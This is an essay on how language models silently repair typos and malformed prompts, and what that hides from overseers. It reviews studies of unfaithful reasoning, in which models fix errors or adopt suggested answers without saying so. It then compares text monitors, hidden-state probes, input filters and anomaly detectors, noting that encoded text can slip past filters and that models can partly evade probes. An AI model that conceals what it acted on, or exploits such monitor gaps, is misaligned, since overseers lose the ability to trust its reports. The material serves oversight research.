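*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gave five code models incorrect instructions for repairing a program. When asked to evaluate the instruction, the models overwhelmingly classified it as wrong. When asked to write the repair, the same models made more errors with the instruction than without it. The paper concludes that the models detect the error and follow the instruction anyway. However, asking a model to evaluate the instruction prompts a check that it may not carry out while writing code. The result shows that the models could have detected the error, but showing that they did would require probing their hidden states during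 code generation.

### Errors planted in the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can mention a repair there. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, tested whether they do. They collected correct solutions to mathematical word problems from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. In each solution they changed a number that affected the result, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Human annotators then read the responses. A correct final answer counted as a recovery, and the annotators classified how the model had recovered.

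In the study, a recovery counted as *faithful* if the text showed how the model got back to the right value, and *unfaithful* if the right value appeared without explanation or after incoherent text. Faithful recoveries include responses that name the error ("I'm sorry, that's not correct") and responses that redo the sum or write the right number without comment. In one example, the question gives five tons of grapes per acre and the planted text has seven. The continuation multiplies by five and never mentions seven. This silent repair counts as a faithful recovery. The faithful rates are therefore upper limits on how often a model named the error.

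The researchers compared small errors, which added 1 to the number, with large ones, which added 101. These are the results for GSM8K, a set of school-level problems:

| Model | Error | Faithful recovery | Unfaithful recovery | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 51% | 28% | 21% |
| | +101 | 81% | 17% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 3% | 65% | 32% |
| | +101 | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 3% | 29% | 68% |
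| | +101 | 7% | 72% | 21% |

All three models recovered more often from large errors, which are easier to notice. The gain came entirely from faithful recoveries for GPT-4 and entirely from unfaithful ones for Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus therefore recovered without showing how more often when the error was more obvious.

When Yee and colleagues replaced ten characters in the text before the wrong number with typos, all three models also recovered more often, as the noisy-channel account predicts for text that looks error-prone. On GSM8K, GPT-4's faithful recoveries rose from 52% to 69% and its unfaithful ones fell from 27% to 14%. Claude 3 Opus's unfaithful recoveries instead rose from 66% to 97%. A reader of its solutions would have seen typos, a wrong number and then a correct answer, with no explanation of how the model reached it.

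In a test with GPT-4 only, Yee and colleagues made an error look more credible by changing a calculated number in two places instead of one. Faithful recoveries fell from 51–68% to 13–25% across the four sets of problems, while unfaithful recoveries rose on two sets and fell on the other two. The evidence that leads a model to correct an error openly therefore seems to matter less when it corrects one without saying so. They infer that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery, although they studied only text, not hidden states.

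Adding "being careful to notice and fix any mistakes" to the prompt raised Claude 3 Opus's faithful recoveries from 2–4% to 12–17%, but most of its recoveries remained unfaithful. The models tested are now more than two years old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the method would work on any model whose reasoning researchers can edit.

### Errors the model made itself

Tests with planted errors don't show whether models silently correct their own. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases, which they call *restoration errors*. They collected one solution per problem from five models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three sets of mathematics and physics problems. Another model then checked each correct solution in several passes for a mistake that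 a later step had fixed without comment.

It flagged between 0% and 0.12% of the correct solutions on GSM8K, and at most 2.14% on any set. In one flagged solution, GPT-4o had to find the number of bananas in a basket, which was twice the 70 already eaten. It wrote the incorrect equation *y* = 2 × *y*, and two steps later used *y* = 2 × 70 = 140 without mentioning the change.

Arcuschin and colleagues report a negative result. They attribute all the silent corrections they found to contamination, meaning that the problem and its answer were probably in the training data. A model that remembers the answer can give it whatever steps it writes. They acknowledge that their evidence for contamination is indirect. They show that two other models could recall the wording of old competition problems, but they didn't test whether the five models had memorised the problems with flagged solutions. If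 contamination is the explanation, the answer came from memory and not from a hidden correction, but the written steps are no more accurate as an account of how the model got it.

The automatic judge was also imperfect. In one printed example, DeepSeek V3 calculates that a banana would cost minus 60 dollars. The model writes that the problem statement probably contains an error and that it will continue with plus 60. The judge's comment labels this a major unfaithful step, even though the model reported the repair. Yee and colleagues had tried to build an automatic judge for their own study but could not make one accurate enough.

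The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because they measure different quantities. Yee and colleagues put an error into every solution and measured how often the model recovered. Arcuschin and colleagues measured how many correct solutions contained an error that the model had made and then silently fixed. That share depends on how often models make errors in the first place:

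share of correct solutions ≈ P(error) × P(silent recovery, given an error) / P(correct)

Unfaithful recovery, in which a model corrects an error without saying so, could be common after an error and still be rare in a large collection of solutions. If a model makes an error in 2% of its solutions, recovers unfaithfully from half of those errors, and nearly always gets the right answer, then about 1% of its correct solutions contain an unfaithful recovery.

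A model's own errors also differ from planted ones. Yee and colleagues used only problems that the model had already solved, and replaced a correct number in its solution with a wrong one, so the model had everything it needed to recover. A model often makes its own mistakes because it lacks the right value, and these mistakes then lead to wrong answers, which Arcuschin and colleagues excluded. In this respect, a planted error is more like a typo in the input than a mistake in reasoning. It is the better guide to how a model continues a text that someone else has damaged.

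Arcuschin and colleagues also found that, on hard problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, models often reached a correct answer through a clearly illogical step without acknowledging the gap. A second AI judge identified such steps in 10% of DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions and 43% of an older Qwen model's. The strongest models classified the same steps as illogical when asked about them separately.

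### The argument over visible reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses silent correction to argue that written reasoning does not explain a model's answer unless other tests confirm that the written steps helped produce it. In its example, a model calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to get the right perimeter. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so something other than those steps must have supplied the 13.

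One possible explanation is that models often have several routes to the same answer. A model might calculate a square root and also remember it, so damage to one route need not affect the result. Barez and colleagues argue that a single line of text can describe at most one of these routes.

Their claim about frequency is less well supported. They write that silent corrections appear often in multi-step mathematics, citing a 2025 workshop version of Arcuschin and colleagues' paper. The 2026 version presents the search for such corrections as a negative result. (Arcuschin is an author of both papers.) The planted-error experiments support the claim that models *can* recover silently, but there is little evidence that they often do so in their own work.

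Barez and colleagues also note that a reader can detect this failure without access to the model, because the 16 and the 13 are both on the page. A silent repair of the input is harder to detect. If the prompt contains "youneg" and the model reasons about "young" throughout, its reasoning is consistent, and a reader can find the change only by checking the original prompt.

Defenders of visible reasoning reply that it can be useful without being complete. They argue that a model needs the written steps to solve hard tasks, so the steps must contain at least some of the real computation. Barez and colleagues accept that this may be true of some complex tasks and recommend judging it task by task.

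That defence covers only the parts of a task that a model needs to write out. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, models often restored a misspelled word within their layers, before writing anything, so they didn't need to write out the repair. An overseer therefore learns very little about whether a repair took place from a reasoning trace that doesn't mention one.

Models also leave larger influences from the prompt out of their reasoning. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers added a suggested answer to each question. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers have warned that such tests can overstate the problem. A suggested answer is not malformed input, but when a model doesn't mention either one, an overseer can't tell from the reasoning what in the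 prompt the model acted on.

### Is silence just good manners?

On one view, repairing input without saying so is ordinary courtesy, and training models to report more repairs would make them worse. Most people who receive an email with "teh" in it don't mention the typo in their reply. A model that listed every misspelling would be tiresome, and users would soon stop reading its notes, including the important ones.

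There is evidence that asking models to look for faults can cause new errors. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) had models check and fix programs over several rounds. The models were too eager to find bugs and broke programs that had been correct, while only a minority of the faulty programs ended up working. Asking models to report every suspected error in a prompt could likewise produce many false reports.

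The objection is right about "teh", but the reason is that nothing depends on it. A rough rule is to mention a repair when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the repair is wrong, *L* is the loss that the user could avoid by knowing about it, and *c* is the cost of reading the note. For "teh", *p* is almost zero. Suppose instead that a user asks an agent, a model that can act on files and run programs, to delete the folder `reprots_old`, and the agent finds one called `reports_old`. The repair is probably right. But if there is a 2% chance that it is wrong, and the folder holds ten hours of work, the expected loss is 12 minutes, far more than the few seconds it takes to read a question. The question also has to come before the deletion, since a note afterwards can't prevent the loss.

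Whether a note about a repair is useful depends on the task as well as the damage. A model can repair the string `( [ x ) ; x` by adding the missing `]`, which makes the first item `( [ x ] )`, or by deleting the `[`, which makes it `( x )`. If the user wants only the second item, both repairs give the same answer and a note adds nothing. If the user wants the first item copied, the model has to choose a repair, and the user can't tell from the result that there was a choice.

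In transcription, grading and code tracing, repairing an error can be a mistake even when the model correctly infers what the writer intended, because the repair misleads a reader who needs to know what was actually written. A lawyer may need to know that a contract has the wrong date, and a teacher needs to see the student's wrong sign.

Leaving an error in the input unreported is even riskier when the error is in an instruction. "Do now delete the old backups" is one letter away from "Do not delete the old backups". The user could have meant either, and the two call for opposite actions. If the agent deletes the backups and reports only that it has finished, someone reviewing its work will assume that the instruction was clear. If the agent mentions the odd wording before acting, the reviewer can ask the user what they meant while the backups still exist.

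An overseer may also care about repairs that no individual user would want to hear about. One misspelled instruction is unremarkable, but the same unusual misspelling in hundreds of requests may mean that someone is testing what the model will accept. The agent can record such repairs in a log instead of interrupting users to report them.

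## What monitors can see, and how to keep an anomaly visible

A monitor can read an agent's input, its output and written reasoning, or its hidden states, and a silent repair affects each differently. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy the first item in the string `( [ x ) ; x`, and the agent writes `( x )` without mentioning an error.

| What the monitor reads | What it can still find | What it cannot find |
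|---|---|---|
| The input | The unclosed bracket | Which repair the agent made |
| The output and reasoning | `( x )`, which looks normal | Any sign that the input was malformed |
| The hidden states | Probably the damage, perhaps also the repair | Either one, until someone has trained a probe for it |

A monitor that reads both the input and the output could work out that the agent dropped the `[`, but it couldn't if the user had asked for the second item.

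The last row is the least certain. Garg and Beck's probes detected damaged prompts almost perfectly, but in Issam and colleagues' translation encoders, the trace of an error faded after training on noisy text. Kaplan and colleagues could often read a restored word from the hidden states, though nobody seems to have done the same for a missing bracket.

### Is anything really hidden?

A sceptic can object that a silent repair hides nothing, because the original prompt is still in the log. Anyone can check it with a parser or a spelling checker, and for code the parser determines exactly whether the syntax is valid. An overseer who has the prompt and the model can also rerun the model to reproduce its hidden states, apart from small numerical differences.

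An overseer can use the log to count prompts with unclosed brackets, without needing the model to report them. But the log doesn't show whether the model processed the input as `( [ x ] ) ; x` or `( x ) ; x`. An overseer who recomputes the hidden states still needs a probe that can distinguish the two readings.

Experiments by Gibson and colleagues suggest that people also repair errors as they read. A log reviewer who skims "Do now delete the old backups" may read "not" for "now" and conclude that the agent disobeyed an order.

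The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. A log is most useful for investigations, because the backups are already gone by the time someone reads it.

### When the monitor and the model repair differently

A monitor that reads text is often a different model from the one it oversees, with its own tokenizer and training data. If the text is damaged, each model has to repair it, and their repairs may differ.

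Under the noisy-channel account, this can happen even if both models reason well. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an omission rate of 3% made `( x )` the more probable reading. Suppose the agent assumes this rate, but the monitor has seen more text with missing brackets and estimates 6%. The monitor's weights are then 0.0012 for `( [ x ] )` and 0.0010 for `( x )`, so it prefers `( [ x ] )`, with a probability of about 55%.

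If square brackets marked confidential items, the monitor would approve a message that marks `x` as confidential, while the agent would act on one that doesn't. Similarly, a monitor could read "Do not delete the old backups" and see no risk, while the agent starts deleting them. Deliberate changes to the text can also cause this kind of mismatch. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) notes that a filter can misread altered text that the model still understands.

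One remedy is to let the monitor see what the model does with the text. Anthropic's earlier safeguards used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the response together with the prompt. Testers who tried to get past the safeguards found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new system's rate is about half the old one's, though two cases are too few for a precise estimate. In the backup example, an exchange classifier might misread the instruction at first, but the deletion commands in the response would contradict that reading.

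A hidden-state monitor also avoids the problem, because it reads the states of the model that acts, so there is no second reader that might repair the input differently. This advantage follows from the design, but no published experiment seems to have measured it on malformed input.

### What happened when the internet accepted faulty input

Internet engineers have long experience with silent repair. An early specification of the Internet Protocol, the rules for delivering packets of data, advised programmers to make their software conservative in what it sends and liberal in what it accepts. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), published by the Internet Architecture Board as RFC 9413, describes the consequences of this advice.

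The advice had a sensible purpose, which was to let programs communicate even if their programmers interpreted the specification differently. Many engineers credit the rule with helping the internet succeed. Later guidance was to discard faulty input silently when in doubt, and some engineers took the rule to mean that software should work out what the sender had intended.

Over time, this tolerance caused what Thomson and Schinazi call *protocol decay*. A program sends slightly faulty messages, other programs accept them, and its developers never learn of the fault. New programs then have to accept the same faulty messages to work with the existing ones. Eventually the fault becomes part of the standard in practice. For example, TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, lets a program list its optional features in any order. Some widely used servers broke the connection if the last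 item in the list was empty, so developers of other software had to arrange their lists to avoid this bug.

Thomson and Schinazi recommend failing visibly. If a program stops with a clear error message, the developer who caused the fault finds out quickly and can fix it. They warn that hiding the effects of faulty messages also hides bugs, and that this is most dangerous when security depends on both sides agreeing on what a message means. Security depends on the same agreement between a monitor and the model it guards.

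The recommendation depends on developers being able to update their software, which is not possible for every device. Thomson and Schinazi also accept that flexibility can help when people write the input themselves, as they do with web pages. The Board approved the guidance broadly but not unanimously, because some engineers doubted that it applied in every situation.

People type most chat messages by hand, so rejecting every typo would make little sense. Strict checks are better suited to prompts that software assembles from templates. Suppose a company's template has had an unclosed bracket for a year, and its model has always repaired it by adding the missing `]`. If the company switches to a model that deletes the `[` instead, the meaning of every request changes at once, and nobody has a record of the original fault. A strict check on the template would have exposed the fault on the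 first day.

A protocol can also take a middle course between strictness and guesswork. Routers use a protocol called BGP to tell one another which routes are available. The specification required a router to reset the whole session after a malformed update, but many operators found milder solutions, such as treating only the affected route as withdrawn. A later standard adopted this practice and set precise rules for each type of error. Routers that follow it recover from a given error in the same way, whereas two language models may handle the same malformed input differently.

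### Input filters

The simplest automatic input monitors measure how surprising a prompt is to a language model. *Perplexity* combines the probabilities *p* of the prompt's *n* tokens, each given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p* )

If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If a typo leaves two of the tokens with a probability of 0.0001 instead, the perplexity doubles to about 20 in a 20-token prompt but rises only to 10.7 in a 200-token prompt. A filter with a fixed perplexity threshold would therefore miss typos in long prompts that it would flag in short ones.

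Perplexity is also a poor guide to hostile intent, since harmless text can score high if it is noisy or mixes languages. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested perplexity on 1,012 prompts to which attack programs had added text and 1,012 harmless prompts with similar perplexity. With Llama-2-7B, its ROC-AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Filters that score short stretches of text separately reached an F1 of at most 0.74, compared with 0.67 for flagging every prompt.

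Their own detector did better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.82. At each token, it measures how uncertain the model is about the next one. It compares this with the usual level of uncertainty in the system prompt, the fixed instructions that come before the user's message. The result, *Z*, is positive when the model is more uncertain than usual. The detector keeps a running total that can't fall below zero,

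*W*(*t*) = max( 0, *W*(*t* − 1) + *Z*(*t*) )

and raises an alarm when *W* passes a threshold. It responds to a lasting change and not to a brief one, so a single typo should rarely trigger it. That is useful for finding inserted attacks but not for recording every repair.

Zychlinski and Kainan's filter takes even less computation, because it only measures the average number of characters per token. GPT-4o's tokenizer split one 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. An encoded version took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. With a threshold of 2.92, the filter distinguished encoded prompts from ordinary English ones with 99.8% accuracy. It was unreliable on Chinese and Arabic text until the researchers added a second tokenizer. It would not detect "youneg", since one extra token hardly changes the average.

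Malformed text is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack, and none of these filters can stop hostile requests in ordinary prose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of such defences, reports that a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent text, although 346 were successful attacks.

### Normalization can erase the evidence

Some systems *normalize* text before a monitor reads it, replacing unusual forms of characters with standard ones. Mibayashi and Ohshima tested wide Latin letters, which a system can replace with ordinary ones without losing anything most readers need. Misspellings are harder to normalize because no fixed rule can determine which word the writer meant. Consistent with this, *NormDetect* (2026), on detecting machine-written web text, reports that normalization made no difference to detection when the text contained misspellings.

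Normalization can also remove what a detector needs to learn from. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, trained a detector of AI-written text on a collection that includes deliberately altered copies of the same articles. In a sample of 1,892 texts, normalization turned 35.4% into exact duplicates of others, so three kinds of alteration disappeared from the training data. The researchers then compared raw and normalized text at each stage:

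| Training text | Text at test time | AI-written texts caught, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Normalized | 96.6% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.5% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% |
| Normalized | Raw | 79.5% |

The detector performed best when trained on raw text and run on normalized versions of new documents. Nearly all of the benefit of normalizing at test time came from two of the twelve kinds of alteration.

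These figures are for AI-written text, not prompts, but prompt logs carry the same risk. The sceptic's argument holds only if an overseer can see the original input, which is lost when a system normalizes each prompt and stores only the result. A safer system normalizes a copy and keeps both versions.

### Probes in deployed systems

Probes add little computation because the model has already produced the hidden states they read. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that leading laboratories already use probes as safeguards, but finds that models can partly evade simple probes. The deployed probes detect harmful requests, not malformed text.

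Cunningham and colleagues describe a probe that monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes. If the probe's score is high, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier that reads the text, and then combines the two scores. Anthropic tried the system on real traffic in December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

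In tests on an earlier model, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Hidden states therefore seem to provide information that a monitor can't easily get from the text. The probe also worked best when it read all the layers. Reading them all could help with malformed input, since early layers may hold more evidence of the error and later layers more evidence of the repair.

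Google also uses probes in versions of Gemini that are open to the public. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several designs for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These are the error rates for a simple linear probe, the more elaborate design they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text:

| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
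|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary short request | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Misses a short attack | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses an attack in a very long prompt | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses an attack spread over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses an attack that another model has reworded | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage in a very long prompt has little effect on the result. Its failure shows how badly a probe can do on input unlike its training data, and a probe trained only on clean text could fail on damaged text for similar reasons. Kramár and colleagues also found that the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors together than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8%, to Gemini.

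More recent probes do better in long sessions. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe for Beam, a model made by Reflection AI. They divided recordings of agents at work into short sections, each covering one request or action, and trained the probe on over a million labelled sections. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful sections in new recordings, while the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, caught 72.7%. Both used thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless recordings.

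The text monitors had advantages too. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and the three text monitors flagged 0.09% or fewer, although the text monitors judged each session as a whole. The text monitors also did better on standalone requests when few false alarms were acceptable.

All these tests were about harmful requests, so they show little about how typos affect the probes. If a model corrects a misspelled word in its middle layers, a probe that reads later layers may not detect the misspelling. Researchers could check this by adding typos to the existing test sets and measuring each probe again, layer by layer.

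### Flagging anything unusual

A probe learns from labelled examples of what it should find. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* instead learns what a model's internal activity looks like on trusted inputs, then flags any input on which it looks too different. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance² = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)

Here *h* is the new hidden state, *μ* is the average hidden state over the trusted inputs, and the matrix Σ describes how the trusted states vary. A deviation counts for more in directions where the trusted states vary little.

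Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models with a planted fault. They trained each model to answer correctly if the prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule if it contained a name from another. The detectors learned from easy questions with names from the first group. They then had to pick out the cases with names from the second group among harder questions. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over all the detectors for some of the tasks:

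| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic, but on Llama their accuracy was close to chance for most other tasks. Llama had hardly learned the faulty rule for some of those tasks, so there was little to detect. But the detectors also failed on populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned the rule. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works for all models and tasks. Combining detectors may not help much, because those based on hidden states mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

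The method is appealing for malformed input because it doesn't require a list of every possible mistake. But it would also flag an unfamiliar topic or language. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out that training on vast amounts of web text makes familiar and unfamiliar input harder to tell apart. Web text is full of typos, so a model may process a typo much like any other text. A successful repair makes detection harder still, since it brings the hidden state closer to that of the correct word.

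### What an alarm for malformed input would catch

Even a good detector of malformed input would be poor at identifying attacks. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 50,000 are malformed, and 100 of those are hostile. An alarm catches 95% of malformed requests, hostile or not, and also goes off for 2% of well-formed requests. It would go off about 66,500 times, and about 95 of those alarms would be for hostile requests.

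| | Requests | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed and hostile | 100 | 95 |
| Malformed and harmless | 49,900 | 47,405 |
| Well-formed | 950,000 | 19,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 66,500 |

Only 95 of the 66,500 alarms, or about 0.14%, involve a hostile request, so a reviewer would have to read about 700 to find one. Improving the detector would hardly help, because most malformed requests come from people who type badly. Even a perfect detector would raise 50,000 alarms, of which 100, or 0.2%, would involve a hostile request.

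A second check that looks for something other than damage helps much more. If it keeps 90% of the hostile requests and 1% of the rest, about 750 alarms remain, and roughly 11% of them are hostile. Cunningham and colleagues' system narrows its alarms similarly. At the rates they measured, its probe would pass 55,000 of a million requests on to the next check, and the full system would flag 500. When choosing their threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack.

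These numbers are a reason not to interrupt users for every malformed request. Keeping a record is still worthwhile, because it takes almost no resources and could help a developer fix a faulty template after one report instead of thousands.

### Designs that repair and report

A system can repair its input and still keep the error visible, as Diekmann and Tratt's parser does by marking inserted tokens. An agent could keep a similar record of each repair that might matter:

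| Field | Entry for the damaged string |
|---|---|
| Input as received | `( [ x ) ; x` |
| Reading adopted | `( x ) ; x` |
| Other plausible readings | `( [ x ] ) ; x` |
| Does the choice affect the result? | Yes, because the user asked for the first item |
| What the agent did | Asked the user before continuing |

The record supplies what the raw log lacks, namely the reading and its alternatives.

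A stricter design would also prevent the monitor and the agent from reading different messages. The system would first write out a corrected version of the request, and both would work from that version. If the correction is wrong, both will be wrong in the same way, so the system should still store the original and show the user the correction before taking any action that can't be undone.

A model's record of its own repair may be inaccurate. An overseer can check it by running the agent on each clean version of the request. If the agent recorded that it adopted `( [ x ] ) ; x`, but its answer to the malformed request matches its answer to `( x ) ; x`, the record is probably wrong. This works only when the clean versions lead to different answers, and if the agent's answers vary between runs, the overseer needs to run it several times.

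Overseers also need to know how many repairs go unrecorded, because a count of reported repairs is a lower bound. They can insert requests with known errors and count how many appear in the records. AISI did something similar with a monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations of AI models. Researchers tested the monitor on cases they had found by hand to estimate how many it missed, and they treat its counts as lower bounds.

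Training could help models record their repairs. Training on noisy input did not require Issam and colleagues' encoders to keep any trace of an error. If the target output for damaged input also included a note of the repair, the model would need to keep enough of that trace to write the note.

The system also needs rules for when to interrupt the model. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes on live models, distinguishes inline probes, which can stop the model while it is writing, from asynchronous probes, which only observe. An asynchronous probe is enough to record typos, but an agent that is about to delete files needs an inline one. The operator also has to decide whether the system should *fail open* (let the request through) or *fail closed* (block it) when an inline probe crashes or takes too long. If malformed input can crash the probe, a system that fails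 open will let that input through unchecked.
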